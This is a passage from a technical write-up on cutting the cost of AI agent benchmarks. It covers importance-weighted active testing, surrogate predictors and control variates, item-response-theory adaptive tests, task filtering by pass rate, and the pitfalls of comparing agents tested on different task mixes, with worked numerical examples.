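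- $N$ is the number of tasks in the pool, and $M$ is the number run.
- $m$ is the position of a draw, from 1 to $M$.
- $i_m$ is the task picked at draw $m$, and $\ell_{i_m}$ is the loss on it.
- $q_m(i_m)$ is the probability that the sampler gave to that task at that draw, among the $N-m+1$ tasks still in the pool.
- $r_m$ is that probability divided by the one a uniform draw would give.
- $v_m$ is the resulting weight.

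A uniform sampler picks each remaining task with probability $1/(N-m+1)$, so every weight is 1 and LURE equals the raw average. The weights are also 1 when $M=N$, because the raw average then covers the whole pool.

The probabilities may depend on all the earlier results without causing the bias that adaptive choice causes in stratum averages. But every task left in the pool needs a probability above zero at every draw, which rules out always taking the task with the highest predicted loss. Farquhar and colleagues suggest turning the predicted losses into probabilities, or picking a task uniformly at random in a small share of draws. $M$ must also be fixed in advance, because the derivation requires multipliers that don't depend on the results.

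### Two runs from a pool of four

Suppose an agent fails one of four tasks, so the losses are 1, 0, 0 and 0 and the true average loss is 0.25. The evaluator can run two tasks. On the first draw, the sampler picks the failing task with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. On the second draw, it picks uniformly from the remaining three.

At the first draw, the failing task has $r_1 = 4 \times 0.7 = 2.8$ and therefore a LURE weight of

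$$v_1 = 1 + \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1-2.8}{2.8} = \frac{4}{7}$$

The other tasks have a weight of 2 at the first draw, and every task has a weight of 1 at the second. There are three possible outcomes.

| Tasks drawn | Probability | Raw average loss | Ordinary weights | LURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failing task, then another | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.179 | 0.286 |
| Another task, then the failing one | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
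| Two tasks that the agent solves | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | | 0.40 | 0.163 | 0.25 |

The raw average is far too high and the ordinary weights give an answer that is too low, while LURE is right on average. LURE's typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.14, compared with 0.25 for two tasks drawn at random. The raw average of the actively chosen tasks also has a typical error of 0.25, so without weights, active sampling would have been no more accurate than random sampling.

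In the same example, an evaluator might instead apply the LURE weights to the successes to estimate the success rate directly. That estimate is also unbiased, but its typical error is 0.40. If the sampler draws two tasks that the agent solves, the weights are 2 and 1, and the estimated success rate is 150%. With a sampler that targets failures, the evaluator should estimate the failure rate and subtract it from 1, and should make that choice before seeing the results.

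### A cheaper model as a guide

The sampler needs an estimate of which tasks the agent will fail. Kossen and colleagues get this from a surrogate, a second model that predicts the correct label for each input. If the target model answers "positive" and the surrogate assigns "positive" a 30% chance of being right, the expected loss is 0.7. The sampler picks an input with probability proportional to this expected loss, obtains its label, retrains the surrogate with that label and repeats. For an agent, the surrogate could be a model that predicts failure from the task descriptions, or a statistical model fitted to other agents' results.

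Sampling in proportion to the loss would be ideal if every result were fixed and the surrogate predicted them all correctly. If an agent's results vary between runs, an occasional failure on an easy task gets a very large weight, which is the same drawback as with rare failures. Let $f$ be the agent's true failure probability on a task and $\mu$ its average over the pool. Each failure has an importance weight of $\mu/f$, which for agent A's easy tasks is 0.35/0.02 = 17.5. The variance of a weighted result is $\mu-\mu^2$, so this method is no better than plain sampling, which has the same variance.

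In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) point out that when the true loss is unknown, the sampler should use the root-mean-square of the predicted loss. For success-or-failure results, this is $\sqrt f$, the rule Uesato and colleagues derived for rare failures.

A surrogate that makes confident but wrong predictions can make active testing much worse than random sampling. In the pool of four, suppose the surrogate gives a near-zero probability of failure to the one task the agent fails, so the first draw picks that task with probability 0.01. If it is drawn first, its result gets a weight of 17. The estimated failure rate is then 850% in one run out of a hundred and averages 17% in the other 99. The estimator is still unbiased, but its typical error is 0.86, more than three times that of random sampling.

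As with rare failures, drawing a share of the tasks uniformly limits how large the weights can get. It also helps if the surrogate makes different mistakes from the target model. Kossen and colleagues found random forests useful as surrogates for evaluating neural networks, and they advise against using the target model as its own surrogate, because the two sets of predictions would always match. Retraining the surrogate during the test improves later choices, but it can't correct the weights from early draws made with a bad surrogate.

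### Predictions on the whole pool

The surrogate can usually predict results for all $N$ tasks, including those the agent never runs. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) trains the surrogate on the observed results and uses its average predicted loss over the pool as the estimate. This can work well with very few labels, and it smooths out noise in individual results, but any systematic error in the surrogate carries over into the score.

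A control variate, like those used with several vehicle surrogates, makes use of the same predictions without this risk. Let $\tilde\ell_i$ be the predicted loss on task $i$ and $\tilde R$ the average prediction over the pool. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues calculate

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\left[\ell_{i_m} - \lambda\left(\tilde\ell_{i_m} - \tilde R\right)\right]$$

The differences $\tilde\ell_i - \tilde R$ sum to zero over the pool, so even bad predictions leave the target unchanged. Good predictions remove part of the noise.

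Suppose the predicted losses in the pool of four are 0.6 for the failing task and 0.2 for each of the others. Their average is 0.30, so an evaluator who treated the predictions as results would report a failure rate five percentage points too high. With $\lambda = 1$, the adjusted losses are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.25. With the same sampler as before, the three possible estimates are 0.25, 0.45 and 0.15, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Their expected value is 0.25, and the typical error falls from 0.14 to 0.08.

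The constant $\lambda$ sets how much weight the predictions get. At the best $\lambda$, the variance is $1-\rho^2$ times that of LURE with the same sampler, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the LURE estimate and the correction. A correlation of 0.8 would remove 64% of the variance. If the predicted and true losses vary by similar amounts, $\lambda=1$ lowers the variance when $\rho$ is above 0.5, and $\lambda=0.5$ does so when $\rho$ is above 0.25. The evaluator can also estimate $\lambda$ from the results, but this adds a small bias that shrinks as the test grows.

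Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, use a slightly different correction. Written for failures, with $\hat f_j$ as the predicted failure probability of task $j$ just before the draw, each draw contributes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat f_j + \frac{\ell_{i_m}-\hat f_{i_m}}{N q_m(i_m)}$$

The first part is the predicted average, and the second corrects it using the actual result. The predictions come from a model fitted to the past results of other language models, and the method updates them after every answer.

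Unlike LURE, this method can draw the same question twice. Wu and colleagues' proof for their confidence intervals relies on this, and they warn that improvised versions without repeats can produce intervals that miss the true score too often. Repeats cause little loss at first. A hundred uniform draws from 500 tasks would reach about 91 different ones, although a sampler that concentrates on a few tasks would repeat them more often.

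The table shows the most each approach could gain for agent A, assuming that the surrogate predicts every failure probability exactly and that the pool is much larger than the number of runs.

| Method | Picks tasks in proportion to | Variance relative to plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| LURE, expected loss | $f$ | 100% |
| LURE, root-mean-square loss | $\sqrt f$ | 47% |
| Control variate with $\lambda = 1$ | $\sqrt{f(1-f)+\mu^2}$ | 37% |
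| Wu and colleagues' correction | $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$ | 31% |

The last figure and the sampling rule are both the same as for Neyman allocation with agent A's three groups. Perfect predictions for individual tasks are no better than good strata in this example, because every task within a group is equally hard. They would help more on a benchmark whose difficulty labels are crude.

### Experiments with language models and other predictors

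Older versions of active testing retrained the surrogate throughout the test, which is impractical with large language models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead gave the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and never updated it. They tested Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters on four text-classification datasets, covering film reviews, financial news, hate speech and subjective language. Compared with random sampling, LURE reduced the error by a median of 32% across datasets, models and budgets of up to 400 labels. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate also worked for the 70-billion-parameter target model.

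Averaging the surrogate's predictions was less reliable than LURE. With a fixed surrogate, that estimate never changes, however many labels the evaluator collects.

One of their variants is closer to agent testing because it assumes that all the labels are known and aims to reduce the number of target-model runs. The sampler favours inputs on which the surrogate does badly, and it chooses them without running the target model. This was more accurate than random sampling on three of the four datasets and about as accurate on the fourth.

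Active testing failed most clearly on film reviews when the 70-billion-parameter model served as both surrogate and target. Berrada and colleagues examined the 45 reviews with the highest losses and found that 75% had the wrong label. The surrogate presumably agreed with the target's correct answers and gave those reviews little chance of selection, so the few that were selected had large losses and large weights. Removing high-loss reviews solved the problem, which hadn't occurred with the smaller surrogate. An agent benchmark whose grader rejects valid solutions could have the same problem.

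These gains may not carry over to success-or-failure scores. Berrada and colleagues measured logarithmic loss, which can become very large when a model is confidently wrong. A few inputs can then account for much of the total loss, which leaves more room for a good sampler to improve the estimate.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* reports less success with LURE on questions that models answer in free text. With 100 labels, two adapted versions failed to beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. One chose questions by the surrogate's uncertainty about each token, and the other by its uncertainty about the answer's meaning. The paper's explanation is that the surrogate and the target are often unsure about different questions, and that weighting questions individually magnifies each mismatch.

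The alternative used the surrogate only to group questions. The surrogate answered each question ten times, and the evaluator sorted the questions into five strata by how much the answers disagreed. Strata with more disagreement got more labels. The sampler chose questions at random within each stratum, so a misjudged question never received an extreme weight. A constant added to each estimated standard deviation kept any stratum from getting more than about 1.7 times as many labels per question as another. The next table shows how many labels each method needed for the same squared error.

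| Benchmark | Surrogate and target | Random sampling | Strata from surrogate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Qwen-3.5 4B and 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen-3.5 2B and 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench | Qwen-3-VL 2B and 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving was 22.9%. The other baselines were proportional allocation and an oracle that knew each stratum's true standard deviation. The method came close to the oracle. At one budget it beat the oracle by five percentage points, which must be chance, so small differences between methods at a single budget mean little.

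Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Active Testing*, kept LURE but changed how questions were selected. They turned each multiple-choice question into a true-or-false statement based on the answer the model ranked second, then used the model's uncertainty about these statements to decide which questions to sample. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on two medical datasets and one school science dataset, with random sampling as the main baseline. The best of nine selection rules reduced the error by 39.6% on average.

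Only two of the nine rules beat random sampling overall. Choosing by the model's own uncertainty nearly doubled the error, and the worst rule increased it 47-fold. Each result averages only ten repetitions, so a squared error could easily be off by 40% or more. The best rule did beat random sampling on all three datasets, but it is unclear why it works. The paper describes it as reducing the influence of overconfident predictions, yet its formula gives higher scores to statements about which the model is more confident.

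Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues also tried choosing a cluster of similar questions first and then a question within it. On one medical dataset, the correctly weighted estimate had an error of 0.0053, compared with 0.0034 for random sampling and 0.0017 for the raw average of the same selected questions. Multiplying the two selection probabilities had produced some very small numbers, and therefore very large weights. A biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one in a small test, but an evaluator with a single test cannot tell when this has happened.

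Control variates seem to make LURE less fragile. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues compared their control-variate method with random sampling, LURE and averaged surrogate predictions on four tabular and two image datasets, using up to 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions. Their method had the lowest median error on the tabular data, except with very few labels, where averaged predictions sometimes did better. On the image data, random sampling beat LURE, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. The control-variate method still beat random sampling, apart from a rough tie on one dataset with $\lambda=1$.

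Wu and colleagues reported the largest reduction, with up to five times fewer questions than uniform sampling for a confidence interval of the same width. They drew on past results covering more than 4,400 models and 21,500 questions. Few agent benchmarks have close to that many results.

### From single answers to agent runs

None of these experiments tested an agent on tasks with many steps. Berrada and colleagues studied classification, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues studied multiple choice, and the free-text study used only questions whose final answers a program could extract and check. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues didn't test language models. Wu and colleagues note that their method applies to any pool of interactive tasks with pass-or-fail results, but their data consist of single questions.

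Some evidence suggests that a cheap model can predict which tasks agents will fail. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) asked language models to judge the difficulty of tasks from ten agent benchmarks without running the agents. On SWE-bench Verified, agents failed 53.0% of the tasks selected as most difficult, compared with 27.4% of a random selection of the same size. The raw failure rate on the selected tasks would therefore be nearly twice the true rate, and LURE couldn't correct it because the selection didn't involve any probabilities.

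Those figures also show that a useful predictor of failure may do little to make the estimated average failure rate more precise. If the failure rate is 53.0% on the most difficult fifth of tasks and 27.4% on the whole benchmark, it must be about 21% on the other four-fifths. Splitting the benchmark into these two groups and using Neyman allocation would reduce the variance of the estimate by only about 9%. A finer difficulty score might reduce it more.

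Most existing work on adaptive agent tests uses other methods. In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, She and Lin (2026) used item response theory to test a company's analytics agent. They estimated its full score from 200 questions (38.5% of a full run), with an average error of 1.03 points. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) covers noisy scores and choosing tasks during the test, but it is designed to rank agents.

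An evaluator who wants to use LURE with agents has to make several changes.

**Noise between runs.** LURE with one run per task is still unbiased, and its target becomes the average failure probability over the pool. But the usual error formulas treat each task's result as fixed, so the estimated error shrinks to zero once the agent has attempted every task. The evaluator has to add the variance of a complete pass,

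$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(1-f_i)$$

which accounts for the 1.4 points by which agent A's score varies between passes through 500 tasks. To allow repeated runs, the evaluator can list each task $K$ times and treat the list as a pool of $NK$ possible runs, which divides this extra variance by $K$.

A rule that chooses tasks by comparing the target model's answers with the surrogate's is useless if getting the target's answers requires running the tasks. The sampler has to rely instead on task descriptions, results from earlier versions of the agent or from other agents, or runs already completed in the current test.

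Agent tests often start dozens of runs at once. The sampler can still draw tasks one after another without waiting for results, though it then adapts more slowly. It must remove each drawn task from the pool and record the probability used for that draw.

If a run crashes or times out, the evaluator must score it by a rule set in advance or run the same task again. Substituting another task changes the selection probabilities, and the weights don't reflect that change. A spending limit causes a similar problem. Failed runs often last longer and cost more, so the number of completed runs would depend on the results. It is safer to choose $M$ from a pessimistic estimate of the cost per run and then complete all $M$ runs.

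## Testing only on tasks of middling difficulty

LURE can recover an agent's average over a pool because every remaining task has some chance of being selected at each draw. Evaluators who want a cheaper benchmark often run only the tasks that best separate one agent from another, which leaves no results from the other tasks to reweight. If an evaluator tested agent A only on medium environments, the agent's expected score would be 50% instead of 65%, regardless of the number of runs. To draw conclusions about the full set of tasks, evaluators have to either predict the missing results with a statistical model or report only how the agents rank.

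### Agents and tasks on one scale

The model usually comes from item response theory. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, an agent with ability $\theta$ succeeds on a task of difficulty $b$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

An agent has an even chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units higher. Evaluators estimate the difficulties from the results of earlier agents, a step called calibration.

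It may seem odd that tasks with a 50% success rate are the most informative, since their results are also the noisiest. But the success rate also responds most strongly to ability at that point. The slope of the curve is $p(1-p)$, and so is the variance of a single result. The Fisher information, which measures how precisely a result pins down $\theta$, is the squared slope divided by the variance:

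$$I = \frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)} = p(1-p)$$

The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total information.

| Success rate | Information per task | Tasks needed for a standard error of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 25 |
| 30% or 70% | 0.210 | 30 |
| 15% or 85% | 0.128 | 49 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.048 | 132 |
| 2% or 98% | 0.020 | 319 |

Agent A solves its easy environments 98% of the time, so they provide about a thirteenth as much information about its ability as its medium ones. They still make up half of its target distribution.

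*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) gives each task a second parameter, its discrimination $a$, which sets how sharply success depends on ability. The information from a task becomes $a^2p(1-p)$, so doubling the discrimination quadruples the information at the same success rate.

### Choosing each task near the current estimate

An adaptive test usually starts with a task of average difficulty. After each result, the sampler updates the ability estimate and picks the unused task that is most informative at that estimate, so a success usually leads to a harder task and a failure to an easier one. The test stops after a fixed number of tasks or once the standard error is small enough. When Hofmann and colleagues used the standard-error rule to test one language model at different stages of its training, the test needed about 20 questions early in training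 and more than 80 midway through.

The raw score from such a test is almost useless for comparing agents, because a well-targeted test gives every agent tasks that it solves about half the time. Suppose two agents each solve half of their tasks, but the first agent's tasks have a difficulty of −1 and the second's a difficulty of 1. Under the Rasch model, their estimated abilities are −1 and 1, and their predicted scores on a benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds of task are 31% and 69%.

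To estimate a benchmark score, She and Lin keep the actual results on the tasks they ran, the set $S$, and fill in the model's predictions for the others:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i\in S} y_i + \sum_{i\notin S} p_i(\hat\theta)\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The omitted tasks count towards this score only through the model's assumptions about them.

The ability estimates of agents that took different tasks are comparable only if a single ability (or a few, in a more complex model) accounts for the differences between agents, and each task has the same difficulty for all of them. An agent with a poor browser tool, for example, may find web tasks harder than other agents do, but not coding tasks. Its ability estimate will then depend on which kind the sampler chooses.

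The model also assumes local independence, which means that once ability is known, the result on one task doesn't help predict the result on another. If a scaffold can't install one software package, it may fail ten tasks for the same reason. The model treats these as ten independent failures, so its standard error is too small.

Finally, the difficulties have to be on a common scale. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) explains that item parameters remain comparable even if not everyone answered every item, because the statistical model accounts for the abilities of those who did. This only works with enough overlap between the tasks that different agents ran. If one group ran only the first half of a benchmark and another only the second half, the results couldn't show whether the second half was harder or the second group weaker. *A Rosetta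 Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts AI models from many benchmarks on one scale, leaves data from before 2023 out of its main analysis, largely because those data are too sparse.

Even when all this holds, ability is a different quantity from the average score. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that both answered 83.3% of questions correctly on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. Their estimated abilities were 1.2 and 0.6, because the first did better on the hard questions and the second on the easy ones. An evaluator who wants the average score should treat the two models as equal.

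### How well adaptive tests work

Hofmann and colleagues calibrated six question-answering benchmarks on the results of 102 language models, then tested six other models at many points during training. Among other things, they measured how well a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. With ten questions, the average rank error was 20.0 for the raw score on random questions, 14.1 for an ability estimate from random questions and 10.1 for the adaptive test. With 500 questions, the errors were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3. Scores from the adaptive test also fluctuated much less from one stage of training to the next.

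Li and colleagues measured the error in the average score, which the work above did not. After calibration on more than 3,000 models, their adaptive tests of 41 to 70 questions had errors of 4.8, 2.3 and 2.0 percentage points on three benchmarks, compared with 4.9, 2.1 and 2.4 for 100 random questions. The adaptive tests therefore estimated the average score about as accurately with fewer questions.

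The best evidence for agents comes from *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026), which replayed adaptive tests on the published results of 166 agent submissions to SWE-bench Verified. With 25 adaptively chosen tasks, the predicted score differed from the score on all 500 tasks by an average of 3.2 points. With 25 random tasks, the error was 4.8 points using the same statistical model and 7.0 using the raw proportion solved. More than half of the improvement over the raw proportion therefore came from the statistical model, which used existing estimates of each task's difficulty.

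*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent's ability into one part for the language model and one for the scaffold. Adding the two parts gives a starting estimate for a new combination before it has attempted any tasks. In Bulut's version, this estimate missed the scores of 36 new combinations by 7.4 points on average. Averaging the same model's scores in other scaffolds did about as well, with an error of 7.2 points.

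She and Lin got less encouraging results from very short tests. They took 574 past runs of their analytics agent on up to 519 questions, calibrated on the first half and tested several methods on the second. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Questions run | Random | Fixed set, stratified by difficulty | Adaptive, one ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.22 | 5.51 | 9.79 |
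| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

This is the opposite of the pattern in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, where adaptive selection helped most in the shortest tests. She and Lin's adaptive test probably did badly at first because a single ability described their agent too simply. A version that modeled several abilities beat random sampling at every test length, with an error of 1.97 points at 100 questions.

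Calibration can also be inaccurate when it relies on too few earlier agents. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how quickly agents operate a computer, compares ways of choosing 32 tasks when only eight other agents' results are available. A method based on item response theory had an average error of 8.08 points, compared with 5.08 for random selection stratified by difficulty. Bulut cites a warning that 30 test takers are too few to estimate task parameters well, but the one-parameter model recovered difficulties accurately in Bulut's own simulations of small leaderboards.

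*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) reports that choosing tasks purely for information tends to select very hard tasks that resemble each other, which makes the predicted benchmark score less accurate.

She and Lin chose the fixed set for production, although the adaptive test that measured several abilities was more accurate. They sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into equal groups and ran one typical question from each. Easy and hard questions therefore keep their share of the score. A fixed set is also easier to run in parallel, and every version of the agent answers the same questions.

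### Keeping tasks with pass rates of 30% to 70%

Ndzomga proposes a simpler rule for agents, which is to run only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. When an agent has a 30% or 70% chance of solving a task, the task still provides 84% of the maximum information. Ndzomga chose this band before looking at the results, then checked others. A band of 10% to 90% preserved rankings better but removed only about 30% of tasks, while a band of 45% to 55% removed about 90% and made rankings less reliable.

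The study covered eight agent benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work, had 101 agents and 23 of the scaffolds. The other seven benchmarks each had between 13 and 38 agents and two scaffolds. The filter removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks, excluding SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark. Where cost data existed, the median saving per agent ranged from about $10 on TAU-bench Airline to $189 on Online Mind2Web.

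Ndzomga validated the selected tasks in five ways, each time choosing them without the held-out agents' results. The next table shows how well the selected tasks predicted rankings and scores on the full benchmark. An $R^2$ of 1 means the scores were predicted perfectly, and 0 means the predictions were no better than predicting the average score for every agent.

| Held-out agents | Rank correlation | $R^2$ for scores |
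|---|---|---|
| One at a time, any scaffold | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| One at a time, same scaffold as the others | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Each new agent, in order of submission | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| All agents with one scaffold | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| A random 20% | 0.90 | 0.54 |

These figures are for the best selection method on each benchmark, so they overstate how well any single method performs across benchmarks. The filter alone had an average rank correlation of 0.910 and an average $R^2$ of 0.670 across all the validation schemes.

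The fall in $R^2$ from 0.90 to 0.54 is probably not all due to differences between agents. A random 20% of agents comes from the same population as the rest, and $R^2$ is calculated from very few of them, two or three on the smallest benchmark and about six on several others. The $R^2$ of 0.65 for unfamiliar scaffolds is more direct evidence that score predictions don't carry over to new kinds of agent.

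Picking the hardest tasks was by far the worst strategy, with a rank correlation of 0.638 and an $R^2$ of −3.36. Nearly every agent fails these tasks, so the few successes are mostly noise. Picking the easiest tasks worked almost as well as the filter, with a rank correlation of 0.894, largely because the two methods often chose the same tasks. On CORE-Bench Hard, which has few easy tasks, all of the easiest ones were in the middle band. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, only 14% of the easiest tasks were in that band, and the filter did clearly better.

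Random subsets of the same size had an average rank correlation of 0.816. On Terminal-Bench they matched the filter at 0.980, and on Online Mind2Web they reached 0.808, compared with the filter's 0.921. Ndzomga calls random selection unusable because its worst result, apart from SciCode, was 0.54, compared with 0.87 for the filter. That comparison is a little unfair, since random selection was drawn 100 times per validation scheme, which made a low worst result more likely.

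On SciCode, only four of the 65 tasks were in the middle band, and the rank correlation fell to 0.736. If the band contains fewer than a tenth of the tasks, Ndzomga advises widening it to 25–75%, then to 15–85%, and not using the filter if that still isn't enough.

The filter also needs past results. Ndzomga suggests that five to ten agents are enough for a first estimate of the pass rates. With ten, a task that 20% of agents can solve still has about a one-in-three chance of falling within the band. Such mistakes do little harm to a ranking, but they make it harder to say what population of tasks the raw score describes.

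### Whether rankings are safer than scores

Ndzomga recommends reporting rankings from the reduced benchmark and, if a score is necessary, a predicted full-benchmark score with a confidence interval. This is partly because, Ndzomga argues, absolute scores are biased anyway. Benchmark tasks are a convenience sample, graders make mistakes, and the score depends on the scaffold as well as the model. Rankings are supposed to be affected less, because stretching or shifting the whole scale leaves the order unchanged.

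This is true if the distortion is the same for every agent. Ndzomga writes an agent's full score $y$ in terms of its score $x$ on the selected tasks as

$$y \approx \alpha x + \beta + \varepsilon$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for all agents, and a positive $\alpha$ preserves their order. The remainder $\varepsilon$ differs between agents. Ndzomga designed the filter to keep $\varepsilon$ small, reasoning that tasks near a 50% pass rate are the most informative about ability. A small remainder is plausible, but the filter can't guarantee it.

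Suppose the evaluator keeps a share $f$ of the tasks. If one agent leads another by $d_S$ on those tasks and by $d_O$ on the omitted ones, its lead on the full benchmark is

$$f\,d_S + (1-f)\,d_O$$

The filter typically kept about 42% of the tasks. At that share, an agent that leads by three points on the selected tasks is behind overall if it trails by more than about 2.2 points on the rest. This could easily happen if the agent is strong on moderately difficult tasks but error-prone on easy ones. Past pass rates can't rule this out for a new agent, and the filter has removed the tasks that would reveal it.

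The original biases don't necessarily preserve the order of the models either. Bulut found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in one company's scaffold, while GPT-4o got only 26% there, compared with 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. But when two models had both run in the same two scaffolds, their order changed in only 2 of 15 comparisons, and the gaps were small.

In practice, rankings seem to be more reliable than scores. She and Lin tried a method that ran only the questions with unstable past results and assumed that the others would turn out as before. When it ran about 20% of the questions, its average score error was 7.36 points, more than twice the error from a similar number of random questions. But its rank correlation was about 0.90, nearly the same as with random questions.

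The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because the selected tasks are also part of the full benchmark, and their runs count toward both rankings. If all agents had equal ability and every result were a coin toss, a ranking based on 42% of the tasks would still have a correlation of more than 0.6 with the full ranking. Computing one of the two rankings from new runs would be a stricter test.

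A high correlation over a whole leaderboard is also weak evidence that agents with similar scores are ranked correctly. Another of Ndzomga's measures implies that the best methods put about one pair of agents in ten in the wrong order when they faced an unfamiliar scaffold. If most of those agents had similar scores, the errors might not matter for a broad overview, but they matter a great deal to someone choosing between the top two.

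Ndzomga's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust absolute scores, but it doesn't show that a particular ranking is right. Bias from selecting tasks also isn't harmless just because the full benchmark is already biased. An evaluator who needs the average over a stated distribution still has to sample the easy and hard tasks.

### Selected tasks go out of date

Whether a task is of middling difficulty depends on the agent. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task and the next version is two units more able, the success rate rises to 88% and the information from that task falls from 0.25 to about 0.10. Tasks that the old agent solved 12% of the time are now the most informative, but the evaluator has left them out.

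Adaptive tests can move on to harder tasks only as far as their calibration allows. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions no earlier model answered correctly all get about the same maximum difficulty. A model better than all its predecessors will soon reach these questions, and their difficulty estimates don't show which are harder. Li and colleagues measured a milder form of the problem by calibrating a set of science questions on models released before May 2024 and testing later ones. With their strictest stopping rule, the error in estimated ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126, and the error in the predicted average score from 3.2 to 4.4 points.

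Ndzomga also found that the selected Terminal-Bench tasks became less useful over three and a half months, although the rankings held up well. A sudden jump in ability would harm the selection more than gradual improvement would. Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark occasionally and selecting new tasks if the rank correlation falls below 0.75. That threshold is rather low for a method meant to rank agents.

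Recent data may matter more than a long history. She and Lin's fixed set of 200 questions had an error of 1.41 points when they calibrated it on 14 runs from one day, and 1.40 points when they used four weeks of data. The agent was fairly mature and changed little during the study. She and Lin advise recalibrating after any material change to the agent's models, prompts or tools.

### Selecting tasks that a model has failed

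Some benchmarks consist of tasks that earlier models got wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably models answer questions that people find easy. They tried each starting question four times on each of five models and kept it only if at least one of the 20 attempts failed. From these they built groups of four related questions, 544 in total. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related questions.

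These figures describe the selected questions, and a model's error rate on easy questions in general is probably lower, because the screening removed starting questions that all five models answered correctly every time. The benchmark also reflects those five models' weaknesses more than other models', which could affect comparisons between the two groups.

Selecting questions that had at least one failure in screening also selects some that failed by chance. If every attempt at a question has a 2% chance of failing, there is a 33% chance of at least one failure in 20 attempts. Any such question that is selected has a failure rate of at least 5% in the screening runs, more than twice the true rate. An evaluator should therefore score the models on new runs.

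Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, used a stricter rule. Its creators tested every question on leading AI models and rejected it if any model answered correctly. The University of Sydney (2026) attributes the low scores at the test's release to this screening. The models used for screening were bound to do badly at first, whatever they knew about the subjects. Measuring how much the screening lowered their scores would require testing them on a random sample of all submitted questions, including the rejected ones.

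## Comparing agents that were tested on different mixes

An adaptive sampler that responds to each agent's results will usually give different agents different mixes of environments. Their raw scores are then averages over different populations of environments, so the weaker agent can score higher. Suppose a second invented agent, B, succeeds in 80% of runs on easy environments, 62% on medium ones and 10% on hard ones. Its true average is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.606, so agent A, at 0.65, is better by 4.4 percentage points.

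### How the order reverses

Agent A leads by 18 points on easy environments, but B leads by 12 points on medium ones and 5 on hard ones, so which agent scores higher overall depends on the mix. The table gives the expected raw scores under the target mix and under each agent's Neyman allocation.

| Mix | Easy | Medium | Hard | A's raw score | B's raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.650 | 0.606 |
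| Best for estimating A | 26.6% | 56.9% | 16.5% | 0.553 | 0.582 |
| Best for estimating B | 49.3% | 35.9% | 14.8% | 0.670 | 0.632 |

If both agents are tested on the mix chosen for A, B appears 2.9 points better. If each agent has its own sampler, A scores 0.553 and B scores 0.632, so B appears almost 8 points better. With separate samplers and 200 runs per agent, the raw scores would be in the wrong order in about 97% of tests, and more runs would make this error more likely.

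Weighting each group's success rate by its target share gives expected scores of 0.65 and 0.606 under any of these mixes, which restores the right order. With 200 runs each and separate samplers, however, the weighted difference has a standard error of 3.4 points, so B would still come out ahead in a single test about one time in ten.

The same problem can affect a decision to replace an agent with a new version. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule for accepting updates that separates sampling error from a mismatch between the test and the deployment objective. If $\mu$ is the expected gain on the tested mix and $G$ the gain on the deployment objective, the rule assumes

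$$G \ge \mu - b$$

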